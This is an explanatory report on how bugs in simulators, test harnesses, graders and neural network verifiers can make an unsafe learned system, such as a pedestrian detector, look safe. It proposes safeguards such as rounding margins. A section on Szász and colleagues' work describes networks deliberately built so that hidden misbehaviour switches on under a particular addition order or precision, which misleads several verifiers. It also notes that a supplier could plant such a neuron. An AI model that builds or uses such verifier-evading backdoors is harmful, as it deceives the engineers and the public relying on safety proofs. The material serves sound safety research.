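# Bugs in the software that validates learned systems: how they hide failures and how a safety argument can bound the risk

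## How a bug in validation software reaches the safety claim

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Language models and programs that detect pedestrians in camera images are examples. Before such a system controls a brake or a drug dose, its makers have to show that it is acceptably safe, and they rely on other software for most of that work. Simulators simulate traffic, and scripts run the tests and score the results. All of this code can have bugs, some of which make an unsafe system look safe.

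Engineers call the system being evaluated the *system under test*. *Validation tooling* is a convenient name for all the software that produces or evaluates evidence about that system, whether for verification or validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual distinction: verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its intended safety purpose.

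Learned systems are hard to verify because a learned component has no written specification beyond its training examples, as the National Academies point out, and no set of examples covers every input. Programs called verifiers, which are also validation software, can prove some properties of neural networks mathematically. But those properties are narrow and the methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers mostly rely on testing.

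Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. An oracle that marks the output of an AI system is often called a grader. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false", which the oracle must check against the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. The right answer is easy to get for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has it in advance, so testers use substitutes, such as a condition that every output must meet or a second program that should agree with the first.

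The results become evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some risk, called the *residual risk*, always remains after all checks and corrections. Under ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, the developer estimates this risk at the end of validation and then either accepts it or changes the design (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*). A bug in the validation software can make that estimate too low.

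### A pedestrian detector and 30,000 encounters

The example used throughout is invented. A carmaker has trained a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and triggers automatic braking. Its safety team describes how it expects people to use the car (which roads, what light and weather, how pedestrians step off the kerb) and draws 30,000 encounters at random from that description, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. A simulator runs each encounter with the detector controlling the brake. A dangerous failure is a run in which the car hits a pedestrian it would have avoided by braking in time. The tooling reports no dangerous failures in the 30,000 runs. The team would like to claim that such failures are rare, and a later calculation shows how rare it can claim they are, given that the tooling may be faulty.

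SMIRK, which Borg and colleagues built as an open demonstrator with a complete safety case, is a real project much like this. It runs in an industrial simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead and the time to collision is under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network rejects images unlike the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the second doesn't reject the image, the car brakes at full force. In its hazard analysis, the team identified two possible failures: the car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when it should not, which they called "ghost braking".

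### One verdict, link by link

The chain begins with a scenario, which the simulator may not run as the tester specified. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. CARLA cannot place a pedestrian on a spot that is already occupied, so a run can contain fewer pedestrians than specified, and by default CARLA does not record how many appeared. In the invented project, some encounters would then take place on an empty road, but they would pass and the log would list them as encounters with a pedestrian.

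When the evidence comes from a fixed dataset instead, errors in the labels pose a similar danger. Borg and colleagues took each pedestrian's true position from the simulator and found a median error of 1 cm in the detector's positions. If the simulator had recorded every pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, the detector would have learned the shift from its training labels. The test labels would have contained the same shift, so the measured error would still have been about 1 cm. The team inspected a sample of the data by hand, a kind of check that could expose such a shift.

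Next, the simulator computes what physically happens, and in SMIRK's tests it also reports whether a collision occurred. If its contact calculation overlooked small bodies, the simulated car would drive straight through a child and no collision would reach the oracle. This bug is hypothetical, but serious simulator bugs do occur. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a study that automatically generated traffic scenarios to provoke bad driving, found 34 bugs. Most were in the two driving systems under test, but three critical ones were in the CARLA simulator, and CARLA's developers had acknowledged two of those when the study appeared.

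The *test harness* is the code that feeds inputs to the system under test, runs it and records what it does. It contains the inference code, which loads the trained network and computes its outputs, and it can run the wrong thing. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code* (Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah, 2015) cites a case from the Apache Flume project in which a test meant for one compression method exercised another because a setting from an earlier test had stayed in place. Similarly, the harness in the braking project could still load last month's detector. The finding of "no dangerous failure" might then be true of that detector, rather than the one intended for sale.

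An oracle can miss an error that also changes the result it expects. Canedo (2026) demonstrated this in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* with an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern whose width is twice their turn radius, and at a fixed bank angle the turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed. Canedo deliberately altered a speed table so that an aircraft flew at 200 knots instead of 230. The pattern shrank to (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width, an error of 24% when the test allowed 6%. The test still passed because its oracle calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrank along with the measured width.

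When Canedo instead took the expected width from the published flight procedure, without changing the simulator, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 deliberately altered versions. These numbers come from one author's study of one system, but the cancellation is arithmetic and would happen anywhere. A braking oracle that got its list of pedestrians from the detector would have the same flaw, because whenever the detector missed a pedestrian, the oracle would not expect the car to brake.

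After the oracle comes aggregation, where a script turns thousands of verdicts into one figure. CARLA's public leaderboard scores each drive by the formula

driving score = infraction penalty × completion score × (1 − share of the route outside the lane).

The penalty is a factor of 1.00 for a clean drive, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits someone and otherwise completes the route in its lane therefore scores 0.50. If the script applied 1.00 by mistake, the same drive would get a perfect score. Foster and colleagues checked the leaderboard code by estimating the factors from recorded drives, and every factor they could test was correct.

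Finally, miscounting can make the claim itself wrong. Vahabzadeh and colleagues report that tests in Apache Accumulo, a database, launched jobs without checking whether they had succeeded. The jobs had been failing all along, and the test failed once the developers added the check. Now suppose that 2,000 of the carmaker's 30,000 simulations crashed before the car reached the pedestrian, and that the final script counts every run without a reported collision as clean. The carmaker will then claim 30,000 clean encounters in its safety case when there were at most 28,000.

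### Why false passes survive

Most of the bugs above push the verdict in one direction. A *false pass* is a verdict of "acceptable" when the system fails, and a *false alarm* is a verdict of "failure" when the system behaves acceptably. Software testers usually call these "false negatives" and "false positives". *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines a test as a false negative for a given version of a program if the test passes on that version but should have failed. Those terms would be ambiguous here because a pedestrian detector also has false negatives (people it misses) and false positives (people it detects who aren't there), which are different from mistakes made by the tool that evaluates it.

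A test oracle can hardly rule out both missed faults and false alarms, according to *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026). When an oracle uses a tolerance, widening it lets more faults through, and narrowing it starts to fail sound behaviour. The two errors have very different consequences. A false alarm blocks the project, so somebody investigates it. Foster and colleagues produced two false alarms when they tried, for comparison, a cruder estimate that ignored time spent outside the lane. It put the penalty for hitting a vehicle at 0.48 instead of 0.60 for one of the driving systems, and got another penalty wrong. Restoring the missing term corrected both.

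*DriveFuzz* reports simulator bugs that were found in much the same way. The researchers replayed recordings of runs in which the car had misbehaved and looked for the root cause, which was sometimes a bug in the simulator, CARLA. They would have missed a simulator bug that made a bad drive look clean, because they would have had no recording of misbehavior to replay.

A false pass is the result everyone hoped for, so the release goes ahead and nobody has a reason to open the logs. The best evidence on false passes comes from ordinary software. Vahabzadeh and colleagues collected 5,556 reports of bugs in test code from 211 Apache projects and classified 443 of them by hand. In 97% of those 443, the test had failed although the program was correct. Only 15 reports, or 3%, concerned tests that wrongly passed or could have. Ten of those 15 were faults in the checking step, and in six of the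 ten the check was missing. In the other five of the 15, the test never exercised the situation it was meant to test.

The study counts only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so the 3% doesn't show that false passes are rare. The study attributes the low share to the difficulty of noticing a faulty test when it passes. Nobody knows how many silent bugs those projects contained. Two of the 15 tests failed as soon as developers repaired them, which means that each had been hiding a real bug in the program.

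Two further effects probably make matters worse, though neither is measured here. First, code that reports failures runs only when something fails, so testing a good system leaves it almost unused. Foster and colleagues could not test the pedestrian penalty for two of their four driving systems because those two never hit a pedestrian in any recorded run. Second, a tool will tend to grow more lenient with every repair if each false alarm leads an engineer to loosen it a little and false passes never lead anyone to tighten it.

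### Three reasons to doubt a clean result

The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If the carmaker's detector has this weakness, there are several ways 30,000 encounters could still end without a reported failure.

The weakness might be real and the tests fair and the tools sound, but wheelchair users might be so rare in the test sample that none happened to cross the car's path. A luckier sample or a closer look could have revealed the weakness. Breaking results down by group can help a great deal. SMIRK's network found 99.86% of pedestrians in its internal test pictures, but Borg and colleagues' breakdown showed that it found only 78% of those who were partly hidden. That small group accounted for 169 of the 191 people missed.

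The team's description of expected use might also leave out wheelchair users. Every tool could then work correctly, but the tests would not cover everyone the system will encounter. The National Academies warn that when a system is tested on recognising unfamiliar objects, nobody can check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones it will meet later. An oracle can also check the wrong thing. SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios count as passed if the car starts to brake. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car started to brake but had slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues list the collision in their results, but a reader who saw only the pass mark would not learn of it.

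Alternatively, the description and the scenario files both include wheelchair users, but a bug in the simulator leaves them out. The fault is then in the tool, and the test report still lists 30,000 encounters with no dangerous failure.

A weak detector needs retraining, an incomplete description needs rewriting, and a faulty simulator needs repair. More runs help only if the sample was unlucky, since another 30,000 encounters in the same simulator would lack the same wheelchairs. From here on, this report covers faults in the tooling. The invented example assumes that encounters are drawn from the car's expected use, so that the choice of scenarios is not in dispute. The remaining question is how far to believe the count of zero.

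## How neural network verifiers come to report false proofs

The carmaker's 30,000 encounters are only a sample of what the car will meet. A neural network verifier covers every input in a stated region. For example, the carmaker could use one to check whether the detector still finds a pedestrian in every version of a camera image where no pixel has changed by more than 1%. There are too many of these images to run individually, so the verifier attempts a proof instead. A correct proof has no sampling error, but a bug in the verifier can make the proof wrong.

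### How a verifier reaches its answer

A verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. It starts with a range for each input, computes layer by layer the range each neuron can produce, and ends with a range for the output. If everything in that range is acceptable, the property holds. If not, the range may be wider than what the network can actually produce, so the verifier splits the input region into parts and checks each one. Most verifiers also search for a *counterexample*, an input that violates the property. The verifier reports "proven" if every part passes, "violated" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise to decide.

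Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x is a change in brightness, from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), and its output y is the error, in metres, in the estimated distance to a pedestrian. It has two neurons, a and b. Each applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + 2b.

The team wants a proof that the error never exceeds 2.5 m. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. This bound is too loose because a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1. Splitting the region at 0 gives tighter bounds. For x from −1 to 0, a is 0 and y is at most 2. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0 and y is at most 1. Both bounds are below 2.5, so the answer is "proven".

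Now suppose the programmer forgot a step in the verifier's code. To get the range of −x, the verifier should multiply both ends of the range of x by −1 and then swap them, because the largest x gives the smallest −x, but the code leaves out the swap. The team checks a stricter limit of 1.5 m, which the network breaks because the error is 2 m at x = −1. The faulty verifier computes a lower end of 1 for −x and an upper end of −1. ReLU turns that upper end into 0, so the verifier takes b to be at most 0 and y to be at most 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. It reports "proven" without splitting the region.

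Running the network at x = −1 would expose this bug, and so would checking that no lower end exceeds its upper end. Larger networks are harder to check because an image has thousands of inputs, and a search can miss a violation in a tiny part of the region. Verifiers are also limited to small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an object detector that its designers had cut down to take images of 52 × 52 pixels. It was the closest network in the competition to the carmaker's detector.

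*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. An incomplete verifier is a nuisance because it answers "unknown" too often, but an unsound one can pass a network that violates the property. A false report of a violation is easier to catch because it should come with an input that anyone can run through the network to check.

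### Where the errors come from

Coding errors like the missing swap can go unnoticed in many places because developers usually write a new module by hand to support each new kind of layer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this work tedious, repetitive and error-prone in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. For example, developers typically write separate modules for ReLU, leaky ReLU and absolute value, even though the code for ReLU is very similar to the code for the other two.

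A verifier can also produce a correct proof about the wrong network or property. It reads the network from one file, usually in the ONNX format, and the property from another, in the VNN-LIB format. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, converting a trained network to ONNX is largely manual work that nobody verifies. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence without a formula, so two programmers could implement it differently.

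A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so a mistake in the file can produce a false proof. To prove that the distance error never exceeds 1.5 m, the user has to write that it does exceed 1.5 m, and the verifier reports a proof if no input fits that description. If a typo puts the minimum brightness above the maximum, no input fits, whatever the network does, and even a sound verifier reports "proven". Such a typo is hard to spot because the file for a one-line property of an image network can run to a couple of thousand lines.

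Until recently VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 of the format now has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. That should remove some of these errors, although tools still fell back to version 1.0 when they couldn't read something.

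Many verifiers pass part of the work to a general-purpose optimiser, such as the commercial program Gurobi. The verifier gives the optimiser a set of constraints that any input breaking the property would satisfy. If the optimiser returns "infeasible", meaning that nothing satisfies all the constraints, the verifier reports "proven", so a wrong "infeasible" leads to a false proof.

This happened to Marabou, a verifier from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, on a 2023 benchmark of small vision transformers (image networks with the same basic architecture as language models). In a footnote to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain that the solver Gurobi could return "infeasible" on problems that should have had counterexamples. They don't settle whether the fault lay in Gurobi or in the constraints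 Marabou gave it. The developers of a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, found the problem, and Marabou's developers were still working on it at the time of the report.

The competition was poorly suited to finding it. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists long runs of vision-transformer problems on which only one tool gave an answer, "proven", so no other tool's answer could contradict it. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images for which an automated search, restarted 1,000 times, could find a counterexample, so a program that printed "proven" every time could have scored close to full marks. Their description for the 2025 competition acknowledges that, because of this filtering, the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

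Rounding can also cause errors in optimisers. Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks that Zombori and colleagues had designed in 2021 to provoke numerical errors inside the verifier. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, gave wrong results on these networks, but DeepPoly and DeepZ, which rely on calculating ranges, did not.

Even a verifier with no bugs can prove something false about the program in the car. The proof usually concerns an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the car's computer rounds. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Adding the same three numbers in a different order, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the ONNX file doesn't specify the order, which depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network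 handles at once.

### The error counts of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, the competition behind these reports, has run every year since 2020. Teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on a few thousand *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores 0, and an incorrect result loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a team's expected score if the guesses are right more than 15 times in 16.

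The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a "proven" result unless another tool supplies a counterexample that works when they replay it. In 2025 they noticed for the first time that the same counterexample could work on one computer and fail on another because of rounding. They therefore published two sets of results, one counting only counterexamples that broke the property exactly and the other also counting those that missed by up to 0.000001.

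The table gives incorrect results first and correctly solved instances second for the seven tools that took part in both years. All figures are for the main track.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 / 1,439 | 437 / 1,057 | 2 / 559 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 / 2,437 | 17 / 2,425 | 94 / 2,637 |
| CORA | 2 / 1,872 | 20 / 1,854 | 1 / 1,776 |
| NNV | 0 / 1,101 | 19 / 1,082 | 0 / 1,991 |
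| PyRAT | 0 / 2,092 | 2 / 2,090 | 0 / 2,679 |
| nnenum | 0 / 1,596 | 0 / 1,596 | 58 / 1,378 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 / 2,575 | 0 / 2,575 | 1 / 3,164 |

The tolerance raised the 2025 error total from 62 to 495, although the tools and their answers stayed the same. All the added errors were "proven" verdicts. SobolBox lost 382 proofs and gained 382 errors, and the other four tools whose counts changed also each gained as many errors as they lost proofs.

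Some of those overturned proofs may have been correct. The two-neuron network's largest output is exactly 2, so y never exceeds 2. With the tolerance, any output above 1.999999 counts as a violation, so the input x = −1 becomes a valid counterexample and a verifier that had correctly proven the property would lose 150 points. The exact rule can instead leave another tool's false proof standing, because a counterexample may really break the property on the computer that found it but fail on the organisers' computer.

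The organisers call the category "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. It includes cases where a tool reported "violated" but couldn't supply a working counterexample, which are not false proofs. It also omits false proofs that no other tool refuted. The counts may therefore be higher or lower than the actual number of false proofs.

SobolBox accounts for most of the 2025 errors. It samples the network, looks for the most extreme outputs near the promising samples, and reports "proven" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". With the tolerance, 437 of its 1,494 answers (29%) counted as errors. The next highest share was NNV's, at 1.7%. In 2026 SobolBox had only two errors, but far fewer accepted proofs, 204 compared with 1,122 under the exact rule of 2025.

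For 2026, the organisers tightened the rule so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly, with no tolerance, on a fixed version of the replay software. A counterexample whose input is valid but whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it, but does not penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the replay software also rounds.

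Agate, a newcomer, had by far the most errors that year, with 955 errors and 254 solved instances. Its developer blames part of this on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. All 254 solved instances were proofs, and none of Agate's counterexamples earned credit, so most of the errors were probably failed counterexamples. The bug badly hurt the tool's score but would have made few unsafe networks look safe.

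The figures for nnenum and NeuralSAT are harder to interpret because the published count doesn't separate false proofs from failed counterexamples. NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 to 94, about 3% of its answers, and nnenum's rose from 0 to 58. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if the listing is up to date, the increase came from different tests and rules, and the errors may have been there all along.

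The best tools have good records. α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, had one error in more than 3,000 answers in 2026. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. A clean record means only that no other tool refuted the proofs, so the competition also includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

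### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Szász and colleagues looked for the worst effects that rounding could have. They distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which means that a verifier's range always contains the output that exact arithmetic would give, from *practical soundness*, which means that the range contains every output that the deployed program could give.

Calculating with ranges, as in the two-neuron example, achieves theoretical soundness if the verifier rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. Szász and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness. If the deployed program may add numbers in any order, its results for some sums can fall outside the verifier's range. The guarantee holds if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding.

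To exploit the gap, they designed a neuron that adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. They chose ω so that ω + 1 rounds back to ω. Added from left to right, the sum is 512. If ω comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right computes a range containing only 512, so its proof doesn't cover what the network does when the neuron outputs 0.

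They put this neuron into a network that recognises handwritten digits and wired it so that hidden misbehaviour switches on when the neuron outputs 0. They also built two easier versions, and a fourth network that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. Each network classifies 98.11% of the test digits correctly when the misbehaviour is off and 0.11% when it is on.

Szász and colleagues ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested eight verifiers on all four networks, running one verifier in three configurations, for ten set-ups in total.

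| Network | What switches the misbehaviour on | Where it appeared | Set-ups misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | Many orders other than left to right | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | ω early in the sum | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | ω first or second in the sum | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | A precision the verifier doesn't use | At that precision, as designed | 10 of 10 |

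Order1 shows that changing the number of images processed at once can change the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, the network got nearly every digit wrong when it received one image at a time but worked normally when it received ten. All the verifiers detected the problem, because even a left-to-right calculation gives a range that covers the misbehaviour. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN failed to detect the problem in Order2. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected it, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these verifiers may have computed wider ranges or happened to add in a different order.

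Order3 never misbehaved in any environment, so the verifiers were arguably right about it. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover every possible order, because nobody can list all the ones a complex system might use. That standard is very demanding. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general, and they offer no verifier that meets the standard. The precision network is harder to dismiss because it did misbehave. It shows that a network should be verified at the precision it will use in the car, which is also an easier standard to meet.

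### Networks that nobody built to deceive

The carmaker has no reason to hide anything in its own detector. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a neuron that adds 1 to a number in the millions and then subtracts the large number. In an ordinary network, adding numbers in a different order should mostly change the last few digits of the output, which matters only when a property holds by a very small margin.

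Such narrow cases occur even in networks that weren't built to exploit rounding. Some counterexamples for the competition's networks, which weren't built that way, worked on one machine and failed on another. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which the rounded network violates a property a verifier has proven for the ideal one.

A sensible precaution is for the carmaker to ask for a proof that the pedestrian score stays above the braking threshold by more than rounding could account for. This requires an estimate of the rounding error on the car's own computer. The carmaker could also fix the order and precision of the calculation and have the verifier follow them, as Szász and colleagues suggest. Another option is to run the network in whole numbers, where the order of addition doesn't matter, but this needs different verification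 methods from those in mainstream tools.

If the carmaker buys the network from a supplier, a margin is not enough, because someone could have planted a neuron like the ones described above. The misbehaviour it switches on can change the output by any amount.

A proof about the network in the ONNX file also doesn't cover the rest of the deployed system, such as the camera. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that compared whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing, and found a 6% difference in accuracy.

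For a detector trained in-house, a coding error or a misread file is probably more dangerous than rounding, because it can hide a large violation. The missing swap in the two-neuron example produced a proof that the distance error stayed within 1.5 m when it could reach 2 m.

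## How simulators, test harnesses and graders give wrong verdicts

Most of the carmaker's evidence has to come from tools that run the detector and grade its behavior, rather than from verifiers. Researchers have found simulators whose verdicts change from one run to the next, and answer keys with many wrong answers. Some of these faults cause false alarms and others false passes. The kind of fault a study reports depends a good deal on where the researchers looked.

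### Simulators that give different results

Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the system under test has changed. Flaky tests are common in the driving simulator CARLA, even though a simulator that starts from the same state and uses the same random numbers should compute the same drive every time.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, cut the 25 long routes of an official CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each. They ran every scenario ten times with the same driving system, a neural network called TransFuser++, and counted the safety violations of each type. They classed 31.3% of the scenarios as potentially flaky because the counts differed between runs. In one of these scenarios, the self-driving car met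 a red car at a four-way stop. It crossed safely in one run and hit the red car in another. In a third run, the two cars blocked each other. In a fourth, they blocked each other until the self-driving car pushed ahead and hit the red car and a motorcyclist.

In a follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same three researchers used a newer version of CARLA and 220 shorter scenarios, each built around one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. This time 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky, and the rule against hitting other vehicles was among the most affected. The higher rate doesn't mean CARLA got worse, because the scenarios and the version of the driving system had also changed.

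Other set-ups have much lower rates of flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that Osikowicz and colleagues also tested, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But the MetaDrive scenarios contain no pedestrians, so they would be little use to the carmaker.

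Part of the explanation is that CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine. To run faster, a game engine spreads its work over several processor cores, which don't always finish in the same order. A different order can change the rounding, as it did with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and so shift a simulated object slightly. Chance and colleagues repeated CARLA tests from identical starting conditions and found that the results varied significantly (*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, 2021). According to Osikowicz and colleagues, the paths of cars and pedestrians in that study differed by centimetres.

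A difference of centimetres can change a verdict. CARLA normally updates its world 20 times a second, and a car at 16 metres per second covers 0.8 m between updates. If a tiny shift in the image makes the detector recognise a pedestrian one update later, the car starts to brake 0.8 m closer to them.

The system under test can also cause the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-control program that behaves differently from run to run in a perfectly repeatable simulator, because the program uses a randomised search to assign lifts. In their first study, Osikowicz and colleagues attributed all the flakiness to CARLA, reasoning that TransFuser++ was fixed and its randomness was under control. In the follow-up, they dropped that assumption and looked for the causes.

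### What teams do with flaky tests

A flaky result can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the carmaker's detector causes a collision in 30% of runs of some scenario. A single run will then show no collision 70% of the time. This doesn't distort a count over many scenarios, because 100 scenarios like this one, run once each, would still produce about 30 collisions. That is the right number if the simulator's variation resembles that on real roads.

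Two ways of removing the flakiness look like good test maintenance but turn real failures into false passes. If the team reruns every failed test and keeps the second result, a collision has to happen twice to count, and the 30 collisions drop to about 9. If it runs every scenario ten times and discards those with mixed results, all the collisions disappear.

Researchers often discard flaky cases, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that they have proposed very few other remedies. The test-selection study also discarded its flaky cases, which was reasonable because it was building a dataset for choosing tests. Discarding them from safety evidence would remove the scenarios in which a slight change decides whether the car hits someone.

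Flakiness also interferes with automated searches for failures, which use the result of one simulation to choose the next. If a dangerous scenario happens to run without a failure, the search may move on and never return to it. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied five test set-ups on two simulators and found that flaky results were common and affected such searches.

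Repeating each scenario would give more information, but it would take a lot of computing time. The CARLA drives that Foster and colleagues collected took about 13 minutes each. At that rate, running all 30,000 encounters ten times would take 65,000 hours of computing, although a single encounter with a pedestrian should take much less time than a whole drive.

A repeatable simulator can still be wrong. The flakiest scenario in the first study by Osikowicz and colleagues included a run in which a software bug let the car pass through a street barrier. If the simulator registers no contact in such a case, the run can count as free of collisions. The bug showed up because the researchers had ten runs to compare. If the car had gone through the barrier every time, the scenario would have looked stable. Chance and colleagues mention commercial simulators whose makers claim full determinism. Determinism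 would make failures easier to reproduce and investigate, but it would not expose a physics error that occurs in every run.

### Wrong numbers without a crash

People can watch a simulated drive, but code that tests a network by calculation often produces only a number. A bug in that code, or in the machine-learning library it uses, can change the number without causing a crash or an error message. Suppose the carmaker's harness swaps the red and blue channels of every image. The network still runs but probably finds fewer pedestrians, so the harness reports failures that the bug caused. But if a bug breaks the code that searches for failures, the search finds nothing and the system looks safe.

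Robustness tests are searches of this kind. They look for *adversarial examples*, inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. The result is usually the *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network gets right and for which the search finds no such change.

A detector with one input, the brightness x of a pedestrian's coat, illustrates how the search can fail. The detector computes a score, x − 0.5, and reports a pedestrian whenever the score is above 0. The coat has x = 0.6, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.2. Many attacks follow the slope of the score. Here the score falls as x falls, so the attack lowers x to 0.4, the score drops to −0.1, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

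If we add a step that first rounds x to one decimal place, tiny changes to x no longer affect the score. The score's slope is then 0 almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow. The attack leaves x at 0.6 and reports that the detector withstood it, although x = 0.4 still fools the detector. Researchers call hiding the slope without removing the weakness *gradient masking*.

A bug in evaluation code produced a false pass for Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples that IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had accepted for publication. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation and traced them to the bug. When he corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

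In response, Sabre added a new component to the defence. Carlini found a bug in that too, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline's. After another revision, he disabled one line of code during the attack and robust accuracy returned to 0%. The next version undid many of the earlier changes and added other components, and Carlini broke it by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

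Carlini's results deserve more trust than the ones they replaced because anyone can replay a successful attack, as they can a verifier's counterexample. A high robust accuracy means only that one search, with one group of settings, found no successful attack on most inputs. Sabre is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such bugs are. It shows that a bug that can be fixed in one line can account for a defence's entire measured success, and that peer review can miss it.

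### Hidden tests and answer keys

Grading a language model is harder than counting collisions, because a correct answer can take many forms. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the original programmers made their fix and should now pass, while others check that everything else still works. The model's fix counts only if every test passes.

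OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

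These are false alarms, because the tests reject fixes that work. The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. Even that is a lot for a collection OpenAI created in 2024 to remove such faults, with three experts checking each candidate problem.

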